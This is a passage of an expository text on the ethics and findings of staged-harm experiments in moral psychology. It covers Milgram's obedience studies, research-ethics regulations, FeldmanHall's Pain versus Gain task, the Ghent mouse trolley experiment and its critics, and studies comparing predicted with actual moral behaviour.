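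These figures make it hard to maintain that the experiments damaged most participants, but they are weaker evidence that nobody was harmed. About nine people, 1.3% of those who replied, regretted taking part, and more than a third did not say that they were wholly untroubled. Nobody knows how the 141 who did not reply felt. The psychologist Alex Haslam (not the Haslam of *Meta-Milgram*), who studied the replies, thinks participants were content mainly because Milgram had persuaded them that they had done nothing wrong and had contributed to something important. Such persuasion could have produced favourable replies even from people who had been harmed.

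The archive also changed accounts of what happened after each session. In 1963 Milgram had described a "dehoax" and a friendly reconciliation with the learner, and for decades readers took this to mean that everyone heard the truth that day. Russell, citing Perry, says that roughly the first 600 participants did not. The experimenter told most of them that the shocks had been real but milder than they looked, because the machine's labels were meant for small animals. Milgram told them this because he was afraid that news of the deception would spread around New Haven. One man checked the obituary columns to see whether he had helped to kill the learner. Another wrote that he had since had a mild heart attack and that his doctor had warned him against tension. His letter doesn't prove that the experiment caused the heart attack, but it shows why participants had asked Milgram for medical screening,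 which he never introduced.

About fifty years after first criticising Milgram's obedience experiments, Baumrind still objected to them. *Baumrind's Reflections on Her Landmark Ethical Analysis of Milgram's Obedience Experiments* (2013) lists among her objections the "destructive obedience" of Milgram's own staff, who kept distressing people because the protocol required it. Perry found that towards the end of the programme, the experimenter pressed one woman to continue 26 times.

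### Repeating the experiment within limits

For decades few psychologists in the United States tried to repeat Milgram's full procedure. Burger's *Replicating Milgram* (2009) repeated part of it. Burger noticed that 150 volts was the turning point in the version where the learner protested aloud, because the learner first demanded to be let out then. Of Milgram's participants who continued past 150 volts, 79% went on to 450. Burger therefore stopped each session once the participant had either refused to continue past 150 volts or begun to do so.

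Burger added other safeguards. Clinical psychologists interviewed candidates and turned away 38% of them. Burger told participants three times that they could leave and keep their $50, cut the sample shock to 15 volts, and had the learner walk in unharmed within seconds of the end. In his main condition, 28 of 40 people (70%) were ready to continue past 150 volts, compared with 33 of 40 (82.5%) in the comparable version of Milgram's experiment. The difference was not statistically significant.

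If 79% of the 28 participants who were willing to continue in Burger's study had also gone to the end, about 55% of his sample would have reached 450 volts. Nobody can check this estimate, because the safeguard was to stop the experiment before anyone could go that far. The screening also removed the people most likely to become distressed, who may have been unusually likely to refuse. Doliński, Grzyb and colleagues (2017) used the same stopping point in Poland, where 72 of 80 participants pressed the tenth switch.

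Vives and Caspar describe a French game show, broadcast in 2010, that still used the full procedure. In it, 81% of contestants gave the final shock while the presenter was there, and 25% did so when she had left the stage. They also cite a 2025 study by Seyll and colleagues in which many former perpetrators of the Rwandan genocide resisted immoral orders, explaining that they had obeyed such orders before and would not hurt anyone again. Niemi, Machery and Doris count 20 replications of varying faithfulness around the world, so obedience under pressure is not unique to Yale in 1961, though the exact rate may be.

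### The rules in force

American law on research ethics grew mainly out of medical scandals, above all the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. After it came to light, Congress set up a national commission, whose *Belmont Report* (1979) gives three principles:

- Respect for persons: researchers must let people decide for themselves whether to take part, and give extra protection to those who can't.
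- Beneficence: researchers should avoid harm, and make the possible benefits as large and the possible harms as small as they can.
- Justice: the burdens of research should not fall on one group while another enjoys the benefits.

The *Belmont Report* allows researchers to withhold some information when they ask for consent, on three conditions. The omission must be truly necessary, any undisclosed risks must be no more than minimal, and there must be an adequate plan for telling participants afterwards, where appropriate.

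The Common Rule, the federal regulation that puts these principles into practice, applies to research that US government departments fund or conduct, and many universities apply it more widely. Under the rule, a study poses minimal risk if the probability and size of the expected harm or discomfort are no greater than people ordinarily meet in daily life or in routine physical or psychological examinations. A review board (an institutional review board, or IRB, in the United States) can approve riskier work if the risks are reasonable in relation to the expected benefits. Review can be quicker for minimal-risk research, and a board may waive some or all of the usual consent requirements if the research would otherwise be impracticable and the waiver does not damage participants' rights or welfare. There is no settled point at which an electric shock becomes too painful to count as minimal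 risk.

The American Psychological Association's ethics code is more specific about deception. Under Standard 8.07 (in the 2017 edition), psychologists may deceive participants only if the study's likely value justifies it and no effective honest method is feasible. They may not deceive people about research that is reasonably expected to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress. They must explain the deception as early as is feasible, preferably at the end of the person's participation and no later than the end of data collection, and must let participants withdraw their data. Standard 8.08, which covers debriefing more generally, requires psychologists to promptly offer participants information about the study, correct any misconceptions they know of, and try to reduce any harm they discover.

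Psychologists may not deceive participants about research they expect to cause pain or severe distress. Any harm they stage therefore has to be believable without being severely upsetting, and they have to be honest about any real pain they inflict. Milgram's procedure would break this rule once he knew how people reacted to it, even though the learners felt no pain.

The British Psychological Society's *Code of Human Research Ethics* treats deception as inappropriate if participants are likely to object, or feel discomfort or anger, when they learn the truth. In one way this is stricter than the American standard, which doesn't rule out deception for causing mild annoyance. It is also hard to apply to a new procedure, because no participants have reacted to it yet.

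Experimental economists, by contrast, may not lie to participants. The journal *Experimental Economics* will not consider a study that uses deception. The rule is meant less to spare participants' feelings than to preserve their trust. Economists study how people respond to incentives, and if volunteers come to suspect that the other player is a computer or that the money won't arrive, every laboratory's results suffer. Most economists do allow researchers to leave out a study's purpose, because they don't consider omission a lie.

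The evidence for this worry is mixed. Jamison, Karlan and Schechter (2008) deceived some participants in one experiment and invited everyone back for another. Deception affected who returned and, to a lesser extent, how they behaved. Krasnow, Howard and Eisenbruch (2020) found little sign that people who had experienced deception before played economic games differently. But the norm affects moral psychology whether or not the worry is right. Under it, an economist could run the orphanage experiment, in which the meals were real, but not the mouse experiment, which depended on a lie about shocks.

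### Three parties who can be harmed

Most discussion of harm in these experiments starts with the victim, who may feel pain or lose money. A researcher can protect the victim by faking the harm, but the person who chooses is then the one at risk. A participant who pressed the last switch in Milgram's obedience experiments learned something about himself that he never asked to know, which research ethicists call inflicted insight. Researchers can tell him in a debriefing that the learner is fine, but they can't change the fact that he was willing to inflict the shocks, and full honesty may make this worse. Milgram saw the problem in the version where people brought a friend or relative, in which one father was pressured to shock his own son. Russell quotes Milgram suggesting to an obedient participant that they tell the friend that the participant had known the shocks were fake.

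People outside the study are easier to overlook because they sign no consent form. They include a passenger frightened by a staged theft and a child in an orphanage whose meal depends on a stranger's click. The Common Rule protects "human subjects", roughly people whose data researchers gather through contact with them or from their private records. Someone only affected by an experiment may fall outside that definition, though a careful review board will still ask about them. The orphanage meals were extra, so no child could end up worse off than without the experiment, whatever the stranger clicked.

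### The consent problem

The mice in Ghent were there because of consent. Bostyn and colleagues explain that trolley cases involve serious harm to innocent people who have not volunteered. Human victims would have to give informed consent, and voluntary victims would distort a basic premise of the dilemma. Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. In a trolley case, someone seriously harms a person who has not agreed to it.
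2. Researchers may not expose people to serious harm without their informed consent.
3. So any human victim in a permissible experiment has agreed to the harm.
4. Harming a person who has agreed is not the wrong that a trolley case contains.
5. So no permissible experiment with human victims can contain that wrong.

The argument is open to challenge at its fourth step, because consent sometimes removes a wrong completely. A boxer has no complaint about a clean punch, for example. But he does have one if his opponent keeps hitting him after the bell, because he agreed to a fight with rules. Someone who volunteers for a shock experiment has likewise agreed only to certain shocks at certain strengths, and can change her mind. The shocks also still hurt her, so a participant who shocks her for fun acts callously even though she consented.

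Consent lessens the wrong of harming someone, but it affects some moral reasons more than others. The usual objection to sacrificing one person is that nobody may use her without her agreement, and her agreement largely answers it. The reason for sparing two people pain depends much less on whether they volunteered. If that is right, people should be more willing to shock one consenting volunteer to spare two others than to do the same to an unwilling stranger, and an experiment with volunteers would exaggerate how utilitarian people are. This prediction could fail, because a participant may reason that all three people accepted the risk and see no need to step in.

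Milgram's results are relevant here because the learner in his cover story was a volunteer. He had agreed to take part and heard the experimenter admit that the shocks could be extremely painful, yet participants were still in turmoil. In one version the learner agreed only on condition that he could leave when he wanted, and 16 of 40 participants went to 450 volts, compared with 25 of 40 in the version without the condition. This suggests that people care whether the terms of consent are breached. But when Haslam and colleagues analysed all the versions together, they did not find the learner's condition among the eight factors that reliably changed obedience.

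Milgram guessed that his results would be about the same if the victim had consented to real shocks. In an undated note that Russell found in the archive, he imagined paying a man $100, telling him everything, and really shocking him while the man did whatever he could to have the experiment stopped. Milgram never ran this experiment. A modern ethics board would probably object to the fee as an undue inducement, since it was more than twenty times what Milgram's participants earned, and would certainly object to ignoring the man's pleas. Present rules would let the man withdraw his consent and end the shocks at will, so his position would be very different from that of a man tied to the track in a trolley problem.

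Researchers can partly avoid this problem by obtaining the victim's consent and not telling participants about it until after they have chosen. But participants know roughly how universities behave. Orne and Holland argued in 1968 that Milgram's participants could assume the experimenter would never let anyone come to real harm. Half a century of ethics review has made that assumption more reasonable.

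The argument about consent therefore works well for severe harm, where step 2 holds firmly and a volunteer would be an unusual victim. For mild harm, it shows that experiments with human victims study something slightly different from a trolley case. That is a reason to interpret the results carefully, but not to abandon the experiments. Bostyn's group evidently came to agree, since their 2025 experiment used human victims and real shocks.

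### Taking one proposal through the rules

Suppose a psychologist proposes an experiment in which three strangers arrive for what she has told them is a study of reaction times. In another room, a fourth person is told that two of the strangers are about to receive a painful shock, but that pressing a button will send it to the third instead. The shocks are real, and nobody has warned the strangers.

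As it stands, no board should approve this. It deceives three people about physical pain, which Standard 8.07 forbids outright. Under the Common Rule, consent must describe the foreseeable discomforts. Even if a board decided that one brief shock was within minimal risk, it could hardly find that surprising people with pain leaves their rights and welfare intact. The psychologist could make these changes:

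| Change | Problem it addresses | Scientific cost |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the three strangers about the shocks and let them refuse | Deception about pain | The victims are now volunteers |
| Let each stranger set a painful but tolerable level, and exclude people with heart conditions | Physical risk | Results may not carry over to serious harm |
| Tell choosers in advance that they will face an upsetting decision about real shocks | Choosers' own consent | Squeamish people stay away |
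| Give choosers no orders or prods | Pressure and the right to leave | The study can't address obedience |
| Interview choosers afterwards and offer a later follow-up | Inflicted insight | Choosers may warn future participants |

With all five, the study has a reasonable chance of approval. The psychologist might also wait until the end to tell the choosers that the strangers had consented. The psychologist would have to justify this under the *Belmont Report*'s conditions for incomplete disclosure, and an economist could probably accept it as long as nobody told the choosers that the strangers were unwilling.

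The right to withdraw causes a less obvious difficulty, because the psychologist has to decide what happens to the shock if a chooser walks out. Cancelling it removes the dilemma, since a clever participant will leave so that nobody is hurt. Letting it go to the two strangers keeps the dilemma, but then leaving is the same as doing nothing, and a distressed chooser can't escape responsibility. The best compromise is probably to offer withdrawal generously beforehand and keep the decision short. Bostyn and colleagues did much the same. They told students that they could quit at any point with full credit and then gave them 20 seconds to decide, and one student left on seeing the cages.

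Alternatively, the psychologist could hire three confederates and fake the shocks. This removes the physical risk, and the victims can again seem not to have agreed. But she must now lie to the choosers, justify the lie, and persuade the board that it won't severely distress them. Some choosers won't believe the shocks are real. Debriefing is kinder in one respect, because she can tell a chooser who pressed the button that nobody felt anything, whereas if the shocks were real she could only say that the person he shocked had agreed to it.

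### Whether boards are too cautious

Researchers who think boards overestimate risk have some good evidence. Yeater, Miller and colleagues (2012) had 504 undergraduates complete either surveys about trauma and sex, which boards tend to regard as sensitive, or tests of vocabulary and reasoning. The survey group reported slightly more negative emotion, but both groups reported very little, and participants rated everyday troubles as more distressing than the study. Milgram's procedure was far harsher, yet 84% of people who had apparently electrocuted a stranger said in his questionnaire that they were glad of the experience. A board that rejects a milder study to protect participants from discomfort may therefore be protecting them from something they would not mind. Rejection also has a drawback, since it leaves psychologists relying on what people say about harm.

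The mouse experiment, which a departmental ethics board approved, is a useful middle case. Students rated their discomfort at making the decision at 5.34 on average on a seven-point scale, and 59 of them, about 30%, chose the maximum. That is a lot of discomfort for course credit. But the rating covers a single decision with a 20-second limit, and students gave it minutes before or after learning that no mouse had suffered. Feeling very uncomfortable about possibly hurting an animal is also not obviously a harm. Sensible ethics boards might disagree about whether this discomfort counts as "severe emotional distress".

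Defenders of caution can reply that averages are the wrong measure, because a board's job is largely to prevent rare bad outcomes, such as the convulsing salesman in Milgram's first experiment. A study in which 504 students filled in surveys or took tests is little evidence about those. The reassuring figures also come mostly from studies that had already passed review, with screening, warnings and debriefing in place, so low distress may mean either that the precautions were unnecessary or that they worked. Participants' gladness afterwards doesn't settle Baumrind's complaint, which was partly about trust, because someone can be glad to have had an experience and still have been wronged by the person who tricked him into it.

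On the evidence so far, ethics boards have little reason to treat mild, brief and honestly described pain as exceptional, but good reason to be wary of deception that works by frightening people. Most of the research that moral psychologists would like to do falls between these two cases. Boards could judge it better if researchers routinely measured distress on the day and again some weeks later, and reported the worst cases along with the average.

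## Experiments with staged harm

Experimenters can measure how accurately a vignette predicts average behaviour by staging harm for one group and asking a second group only to imagine it. Few researchers have made this comparison. In 2018, Bostyn and colleagues knew of only one earlier attempt, the £20 experiment by FeldmanHall and colleagues, but Colman and colleagues soon pointed out that Bostyn's team had overlooked the orphanage study.

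### Pain versus Gain

FeldmanHall and colleagues called their task "Pain versus Gain". They told volunteers that the study was about economic decisions, to avoid prompting them to think about morality. Each participant, the "Decider", met the confederate who would play the "Receiver", and both filled in forms agreeing to give and receive shocks. The Decider then sat in the Receiver's chair and received one shock at the lowest setting. On average, Deciders rated the pain at 3.25 out of 10. The Decider next went to another room and was given a real £20 note.

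On each of the 20 trials, the Decider had three seconds to think and then marked a payment on a scale. After a short wait, the Decider watched a four-second film of the Receiver's hand reacting and rated how distressing it was. The films came from an earlier session in which the confederate really had received shocks, and the experimenters matched each one to the level the Decider had chosen.

At the end, the Decider pressed a button that multiplied the remaining money by a random number between 1 and 10, so an untouched £20 could become £200. If every multiplier was equally likely, each pound spent on the Receiver cost the Decider £5.50 on average.

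The 20 Deciders all kept some money, £12.52 on average, and so paid about 37p per shock. Another 26 people, who read a short description of the situation, said they would keep an average of only £1.53. The difference was statistically significant (t(44) = 7.12, p < .0001). FeldmanHall and colleagues had also described the task to 88 other people, 74% of whom expected participants to keep less money when the shocks were real.

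However, the two groups answered different questions. Deciders made 20 choices on a sliding scale. Readers said once whether they would spend their £20 to stop all the shocks or keep it at the other person's expense. If 24 of the 26 readers chose to spend everything and two chose to keep everything, the average amount kept would be £1.54, with a standard deviation of £5.43. FeldmanHall and colleagues report £1.53 and £5.43, so this is almost certainly what happened. Readers who wanted to split the money had no obvious way to say so, and most of them would probably have picked the generous answer. Some of the £11 gap may therefore come from the wording of the question.

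In a second study, FeldmanHall and colleagues tested what else might explain the gap by writing three more hypothetical versions, each closer to the real procedure than the last.

| Version | People | How they answered | Met the Receiver and felt a shock | What they saw after choosing | Money and shocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 26 | One question | No | Nothing | Imaginary |
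| Longer description | 63 | In writing | No | Nothing | Imaginary |
| Trial by trial | 18 | 20 trials on a computer | No | A blue screen | Imaginary |
| Near-real | 15 | 20 trials on a computer | Yes | A blue screen | Imaginary |
| Real | 20 | 20 trials on a computer | Yes | Film of the Receiver's hand | Real money, staged shocks |

People kept significantly more money at each step from the short description to the near-real version. The near-real and real versions did not differ significantly (t(33) = −0.11, p = .91), but this comparison is imprecise because the groups had only 15 and 20 people. If the amounts varied about equally in both groups, the result is compatible with a true difference of up to roughly £3.50 in either direction. That is still much smaller than the £11 gap between the real version and the short description.

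FeldmanHall and colleagues attributed the original gap between real and hypothetical choices partly to the pull of actual money, but people in the near-real version behaved in much the same way with no money at stake. Their broader explanation fits this result better. They argue that a bare description leaves readers to imagine most of the scene, and that readers then fall back on the rule that one shouldn't hurt people. People in the near-real version had less to imagine because they worked through the task one shock at a time.

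It is less clear which details mattered. People who met the Receiver and felt a sample shock kept more money than those who did neither, although meeting the person they could hurt might be expected to make them kinder. The sample shock is a plausible reason, because it was mild and "painful electric shocks" sounds worse. Colman and colleagues cite evidence that people overestimate how bad unpleasant physical sensations will be, and suggest that this could explain the generosity of people who only imagine the shocks. FeldmanHall and colleagues added the meeting and the sample shock together, so their results can't separate the effects of the two.

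*What we say and what we do* is therefore good evidence that responses to a one-paragraph vignette can differ greatly from average real behaviour, and that responses to a closely matched hypothetical procedure can come close to it. It is poor evidence that hypothetical choices are misleading in general. The distinction between the two formats matters to anyone who converts the task back into text, as researchers have since done to test language models. Because different people took part in each version, the results don't show whether an individual's hypothetical choice predicts their real one.

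### The mouse dilemma

Bostyn and colleagues staged a trolley problem with mice in the room as the victims. Of 208 students who filled in questionnaires online, 192 went on to take part, each in a separate session. Before they entered the room, the experimenter told them they would have to make a real ethical decision and that the study was not about obedience. Inside, the experimenter explained the choice, described the shock as very painful but nonlethal, started a timer and stayed in the background.

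In the laboratory, 16% refused to press the button, compared with 34% in the written version. A rough calculation from these percentages puts the true gap between 6 and 29 points, which makes its direction fairly certain but leaves its size unclear. Bostyn and colleagues aimed for about 200 students in the laboratory and gave the written version to the rest of the pool, so assignment may not have been random. But the two groups judged other sacrificial dilemmas almost identically, rating the utilitarian options 2.99 and 2.97 on average on a scale from 1 to 5.

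The result was awkward for dual-process theory, which Greene and colleagues developed after their brain-scanning study. The theory holds that deliberate reasoning tends to produce utilitarian moral judgements and quick emotional reactions tend to produce deontological ones. Live mice should arouse more emotion than a paragraph about mice, so Bostyn and colleagues thought the theory would predict more refusals in the laboratory, but they found fewer. They suggest that students misjudged what they would do because they had never faced such a choice, or that written answers are partly a way of looking virtuous. The setting may also have contributed, since a student standing at a button while a clock runs down may feel that doing nothing is a failure to take part.

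The more controversial claim was about whether students' approval of utilitarian options in written dilemmas predicted their individual choices about the mice. Bostyn and colleagues measured this link with an odds ratio. The odds of pressing are the probability that someone presses divided by the probability that they don't. An odds ratio of 2 means each extra point of approval doubles those odds, and a ratio of 1 means no link.

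For the imagined mice, the odds ratio was 2.14 (z = 2.17, p = .03). For the real mice it was 1.35 (z = 0.83, p = .41). Bostyn and colleagues concluded that responses to hypothetical dilemmas do not predict behaviour in a real one. The margin of error follows from the figures they give, because z is the natural logarithm of the odds ratio divided by its standard error:

- The logarithm of 1.35 is 0.30, and 0.30 divided by 0.83 gives a standard error of 0.36.
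- The 95% interval for the logarithm is 0.30 plus or minus 1.96 × 0.36, or −0.41 to 1.01.
- Converted back into odds ratios, the interval runs from about 0.66 to 2.74.

This interval contains 1, so there may have been no link. It also contains 2.14, so the ratings may have predicted real choices just as well as imagined ones. Because the result is consistent with both possibilities, "does not predict" is much too strong.

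Because so few students refused to press, the laboratory test was no more precise than the written one (standard errors of 0.36 and 0.35), even though it had more than twice as many students. In their reply to critics, Bostyn and Roets say the laboratory study had at least a 97% chance of detecting a link as strong as 2.14. With a standard error of 0.36, the chance is about 56%. They may have calculated the link for a different unit, such as one standard deviation of approval instead of one point on the scale.

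Bostyn and colleagues also reported a Bayes factor of 5.61 in favour of no link, which means the data were 5.61 times as likely if there was no link as under the alternative hypothesis that there was one. But that alternative was very broad. It gave about a one-in-five chance to odds ratios above 10, and a questionnaire about trolleys was unlikely to predict behaviour that well. Under an alternative in which odds ratios were typically about 1.6 in either direction, the Bayes factor would be only about 1.4, which favours neither hypothesis.

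The timing of the two tests also differed. Students in the written condition read about the mice straight after rating the ten dilemmas, and the text reminded them of those dilemmas. Students in the laboratory had given their ratings at least a week earlier. People tend to be more consistent within one sitting than across two, so some of the difference between 2.14 and 1.35 could be due to the delay.

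The ratings did predict how quickly students acted. Among those who pressed, each extra point of approval for utilitarian options was associated with pressing about 1.4 seconds sooner. Enjoyment of effortful thinking, empathy and psychopathic traits did not significantly predict who pressed. Bostyn and colleagues interpreted the psychopathy result as a sign that students who pressed had a genuine concern for the greater good. The lack of a significant correlation is weak evidence for this, especially since 84% of the students made the same choice.

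### The critics and the reply

Four groups of psychologists published commentaries in 2019. Evans and Brandt (2019) made the most damaging statistical point when they pooled the data to test whether the ratings predicted imagined choices better than real ones, and found no significant difference (p = .32). They also calculated a Bayes factor of 3.47 in favour of no difference, but noted that the study had only a 46% chance of detecting a medium-sized difference. The personality measures can't be used for this comparison because only the laboratory group completed them.

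Bostyn and Roets accepted that the study was too small for this test. They compared the pooled analysis to a company adding a few patients who had effective radiotherapy to the data from a failed cancer drug trial. The combined data might show an overall benefit and no significant difference between treatments, but that wouldn't mean the drug works. The analogy is a fair warning against concluding that ratings predict real and imagined choices equally well.

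Bostyn and Roets's own use of Bayes factors is less convincing. They calculated a Bayes factor of 5.11 for the hypothesis that the ratings predict imagined choices better than real ones. They compared this with the 3.47 for no difference and concluded that their hypothesis was about 1.5 times as credible as no difference. But the 5.11 appears to come from comparing a difference in the expected direction with one in the opposite direction. When both hypotheses are compared with the same alternative, the evidence favours no difference by about two to one, which is still weak.

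Plunkett and Greene (2019) questioned how Bostyn and colleagues' study measured moral views. Most researchers ask for one rating of the utilitarian act, and people presumably weigh it against the alternative when they answer. Bostyn and colleagues instead asked students to rate the utilitarian and deontological options separately. Plunkett and Greene subtracted one rating from the other to show which option each student preferred and by how much. The table gives their result beside the original ones, with 95% intervals calculated from the reported z-scores.

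| What predicted the choice | Choice | Odds ratio per point | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of the utilitarian option | Imagined mice | 2.14 | 1.08 to 4.25 |
| Approval of the utilitarian option | Real mice | 1.35 | 0.66 to 2.74 |
| Preference for the utilitarian over the deontological option | Real mice | 1.56 | 0.95 to 2.55 |

The p-value for the new measure was .077, or .038 when testing only for a link in the expected direction. The Bayes factor was 0.95, so the data were about equally likely with and without a link. Bostyn and Roets objected that subtraction discards information, since a student who approves strongly of both options gets the same score as one who approves of neither. They also pointed out that ratings of the deontological option alone had not predicted choices about the imagined mice, and that the two sets of ratings varied by different amounts, which makes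 subtracting them questionable.

Subtraction suits a choice in which picking one option means rejecting the other. But Plunkett and Greene chose this measure after the data were public, and one-sided tests are more persuasive when researchers commit to them beforehand. Their reanalysis shows how much the "no link" result depended on one reasonable choice of measure among several, but it doesn't establish that dilemma ratings predict what people do.

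Like Cushman and Greene before them, Plunkett and Greene defended dilemmas mainly as a way to reveal how moral thinking works. They added that dilemmas are indirectly connected to behaviour. Psychopaths and some patients with brain injuries behave badly in everyday life and also approve of footbridge-type killings unusually often, as dual-process theory predicts for people with blunted emotions.

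Colman and colleagues objected that the experiment did not test the question it set out to answer. Bostyn and colleagues wanted to know whether moral judgements predict behaviour, but they did not ask anyone whether it was appropriate to shock the single mouse. They used judgements about other dilemmas, most of them involving close, personal harm, to predict a choice about redirecting a current. A student could consistently think it wrong to push a man off a bridge and right to press the button. Bostyn and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection and reported that the impersonal dilemma in their set predicted choices about the mice no better than the personal ones did. This evidence is useful but limited, because the answer to a single question is a noisy measure of a person's views.

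Bostyn and Roets also answered critics who accepted the findings but denied that the findings made hypothetical dilemmas worthless. These critics argued that few people ever face a trolley problem, but everyone judges people who make hard choices. Bostyn and Roets agreed and said they had never meant to declare trolley dilemmas dead. They still claimed that researchers can't assume that judgement and behaviour match, and none of the critics disputed that.

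More recently, Quinlan and Cohen (2025) used the mouse dilemma as an example in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, a critique of dual-process theory. They argue that calling pressing the button "consequentialist" and not pressing it "deontological" assumes that people use only these two kinds of reasoning, that each kind always leads to the same choice, and that nobody makes mistakes. If any of these assumptions is false, a choice doesn't reveal the reasoning behind it. Someone might press the button at random, or intend to minimise harm but freeze.

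Quinlan and Cohen suggest calling the choices "Option A" and "Option B" instead. The finding then becomes that people chose Option A more often in the laboratory than on paper. They propose that a single decision process could produce both results if the real setting biased people towards one response. Similarly, a nervous security guard and a relaxed one might see the same shadow and decide differently about raising the alarm.

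The criticism of the labels is sound, and it applies both to claims that support dual-process theory and to the claim that the mouse result contradicts it. Response bias is a less satisfying explanation. It describes a shift towards pressing but not its cause, and Quinlan and Cohen don't fit their own model to the mouse data. They also have a rival theory to promote, in which people choose whichever option they value more.

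### Forecasts and conduct

Other experimenters have staged a situation for one group and described it to another, without using a sacrificial dilemma. In *To defy or not to defy* (2012), Bocchiaro and colleagues studied whether students in Amsterdam would help an unethical researcher. A stern experimenter asked each student for the names of some fellow students. He then described an experiment in Rome in which six people had spent time in complete isolation. All six had panicked, some had hallucinated, and he had ignored two who asked to stop. He said he wanted to repeat it with students, and asked the participant to write an enthusiastic message recruiting the people they had just named. The message had to include at least two words from a list that included "exciting" and "superb", and could not mention the harmful effects.

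The next room contained a computer, a mailbox and forms for reporting concerns to a research committee. The experimenter left the student there alone for seven minutes. Of 149 students, 114 (76.5%) wrote the message and reported nothing, 21 (14.1%) refused to write it, and 14 (9.4%) reported the experimenter. Nine of those 14 had also written the message, so 123 students (83%) helped to recruit their friends.

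A separate group of 138 students read a detailed description of the same situation. Only 3.6% thought they would obey, while 31.9% said they would refuse and 64.5% said they would report the experimenter. These forecasts were about as wrong as the ones Milgram collected from psychology students. Flattering self-images explain only part of the error. The students also misjudged the situation, because they still expected only 18.8% to obey when they predicted what an average student at their university would do.

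Bocchiaro and Zimbardo (2010), in *Defying Unjust Authority*, found much less obedience when the victim was present. They ordered participants to make up to 15 increasingly hostile comments to a confederate whenever he failed a trial, and only 30% continued to the end. The two procedures differ in many ways, but the contrast is a reminder that neither 76.5% nor Milgram's 65% is a fixed rate of obedience.

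Kawakami, Dunn and colleagues (2009), in *Mispredicting affective and behavioral responses to racism*, staged a racist incident. Yong (2009) describes the procedure in *People overestimate their reactions to racism*. Half of the 120 volunteers, none of whom was Black, went through the scene, and the other half only heard about it and predicted their reactions. Each volunteer in the first group waited in a room with two actors, one Black and one white. The Black actor bumped the white actor's knee on his way out. The white actor then said nothing, made a mildly racist remark or used a severe racial slur. When the Black actor came back, the volunteer chose one of the two as a partner for a word task.

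People who only heard about the racist comments expected to be very upset, and only 10 to 20% thought they would choose the white actor. The people who were there were no more distressed after a racist comment than after silence, and 63% of them chose him. Another group watched a film of the scene from the volunteer's point of view. Their forecasts were no better. In that group, 17% said they would choose the white actor, but 73% of the people in the room did. Yale Alumni Magazine's *Why racial prejudice persists* reports the same pattern with slightly different percentages. It adds that more than half of the study's 196 participants were not white, and that these participants were as likely as white participants to prefer the white actor.

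In Pain versus Gain, a richer hypothetical version brought answers close to real behaviour, but people who saw and heard the whole incident on film were still badly wrong. This may be because they only watched, whereas the near-real version in Pain versus Gain made people go through the steps of the decision. Acting out the procedure may matter more than vivid detail, but no experiment has tested this by varying the two separately.

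People behaved worse than forecast in all these studies, but Teper, Inzlicht and Page-Gould (2011) found the reverse in *Are We More Moral Than We Think?*. Students in Toronto did 15 tedious sums on a computer and could earn $5 by getting at least ten right. The experimenters told them that a fault in the program meant pressing the space bar would reveal the answer, and led them to think nobody would know if they pressed it. Other students looked at the same sums one by one and said whether they would reveal each answer. They predicted that they would cheat on 4.82 sums on average, whereas the students who did the test cheated on an average of 0.96.

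Cheating in this study would cost a psychology department at most $5, so the study is about temptation more than harm. But it also measured arousal as a possible reason that students cheated less than forecasters predicted. All the students wore sensors that recorded signs of arousal such as sweating. Students who were tempted for real showed more arousal than the forecasters did, and the more aroused students were, the less they cheated. Teper and colleagues conclude that forecasters did not anticipate the emotions that would have kept them honest. A control group that did the sums with no chance to cheat helps to rule out mental effort as the cause of the arousal, although this group did not differ significantly from the tempted students on the sweating measure alone. A follow-up study by Teper, Tullett and colleagues, *Perceptions of Affect Shape the Gap Between Moral Behaviors and Moral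 Forecasts*, again found that forecasters predicted more cheating than took place.

Teper and colleagues reconcile their result with the less flattering ones by saying that emotions can support or undermine moral behaviour. Nervousness might stop a student from pressing the space bar, but it might also stop her from defying a stern experimenter. The idea is plausible, but it could explain a gap in either direction unless researchers say in advance which emotion a situation will arouse and how it will affect people's behaviour.

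Another possibility is that people underestimate how much they will go along with whatever is easiest. The students in Toronto could stay honest by carrying on with their sums, whereas those in Amsterdam had to stand up to someone to avoid doing wrong. This would explain why the Toronto students did better than forecast and the Amsterdam students did worse. It fits the mouse dilemma badly, though, because pressing the button required action, and more people pressed it than the written answers suggested.

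### Whether participants believe the harm

All these comparisons depend on participants believing what the experimenter tells them, and researchers handle doubters in different ways. FeldmanHall and colleagues excluded four people who scored above the midpoint on a scale of disbelief, leaving 20. Bocchiaro and colleagues removed 11 of 160 students because they were suspicious, so their statement that all participants believed the story applies only to those who remained. Bostyn and colleagues based their main results on everyone, including the 12 students who were certain no shock would come.

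Excluding participants who say they doubted the shocks were real is reasonable, but it can distort the results. Someone who kept the money and feels ashamed has a motive to say afterwards that the shocks were obviously fake. Dropping such people makes the remaining sample look kinder than it should, while keeping people who truly saw through the trick makes it look crueller. Experimenters can't reliably distinguish the two groups with a questionnaire.

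FeldmanHall and colleagues checked whether doubt affected how much money was kept by the participants who remained in the sample. The 15 who believed most firmly kept £11.75 on average, close to the £12.52 for the full group. The correlation between disbelief and money kept was 0.28 and not significant. But with only 20 people, the true correlation could lie anywhere from about −0.19 to 0.64, so a substantial effect of doubt remains possible.

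The payments are better evidence that Deciders thought there was a fair chance the pain was real. A Decider who was sure that nobody was being hurt had no reason to spend anything, except to impress the experimenter. Yet Deciders gave up £7.48 on average, which would have been worth about £41 after an average multiplier.

The mouse dilemma has no such check, because pressing the button was free, and this makes the average certainty of 55% more troubling. People who read about the mice assumed that a shock was coming, while students in the laboratory thought on average that it was slightly more likely not to come. Even if doubt shrinks both harms equally, a student who refuses on principle to hurt an innocent animal may be willing to press if she suspects that none will be hurt. Doubt could therefore have led more students to press and produced part of the gap between 66% and 84%.

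The results held when Bostyn and Roets left out the students who were completely certain that the harm was staged, but many of those who remained had serious doubts, so this check is weaker than it seems. Researchers also cannot adjust the written group for scepticism, because its members had nothing to be sceptical about.

The figure of 55% is uncertain. It comes from a debriefing in which the students also learned that no mouse had received a shock, and people who have just heard the truth often overestimate how well they had guessed it. Other students may have hidden their doubts to avoid spoiling the study. Asking students what they believed before revealing the truth would remove the first problem, but the question might make them suspicious.

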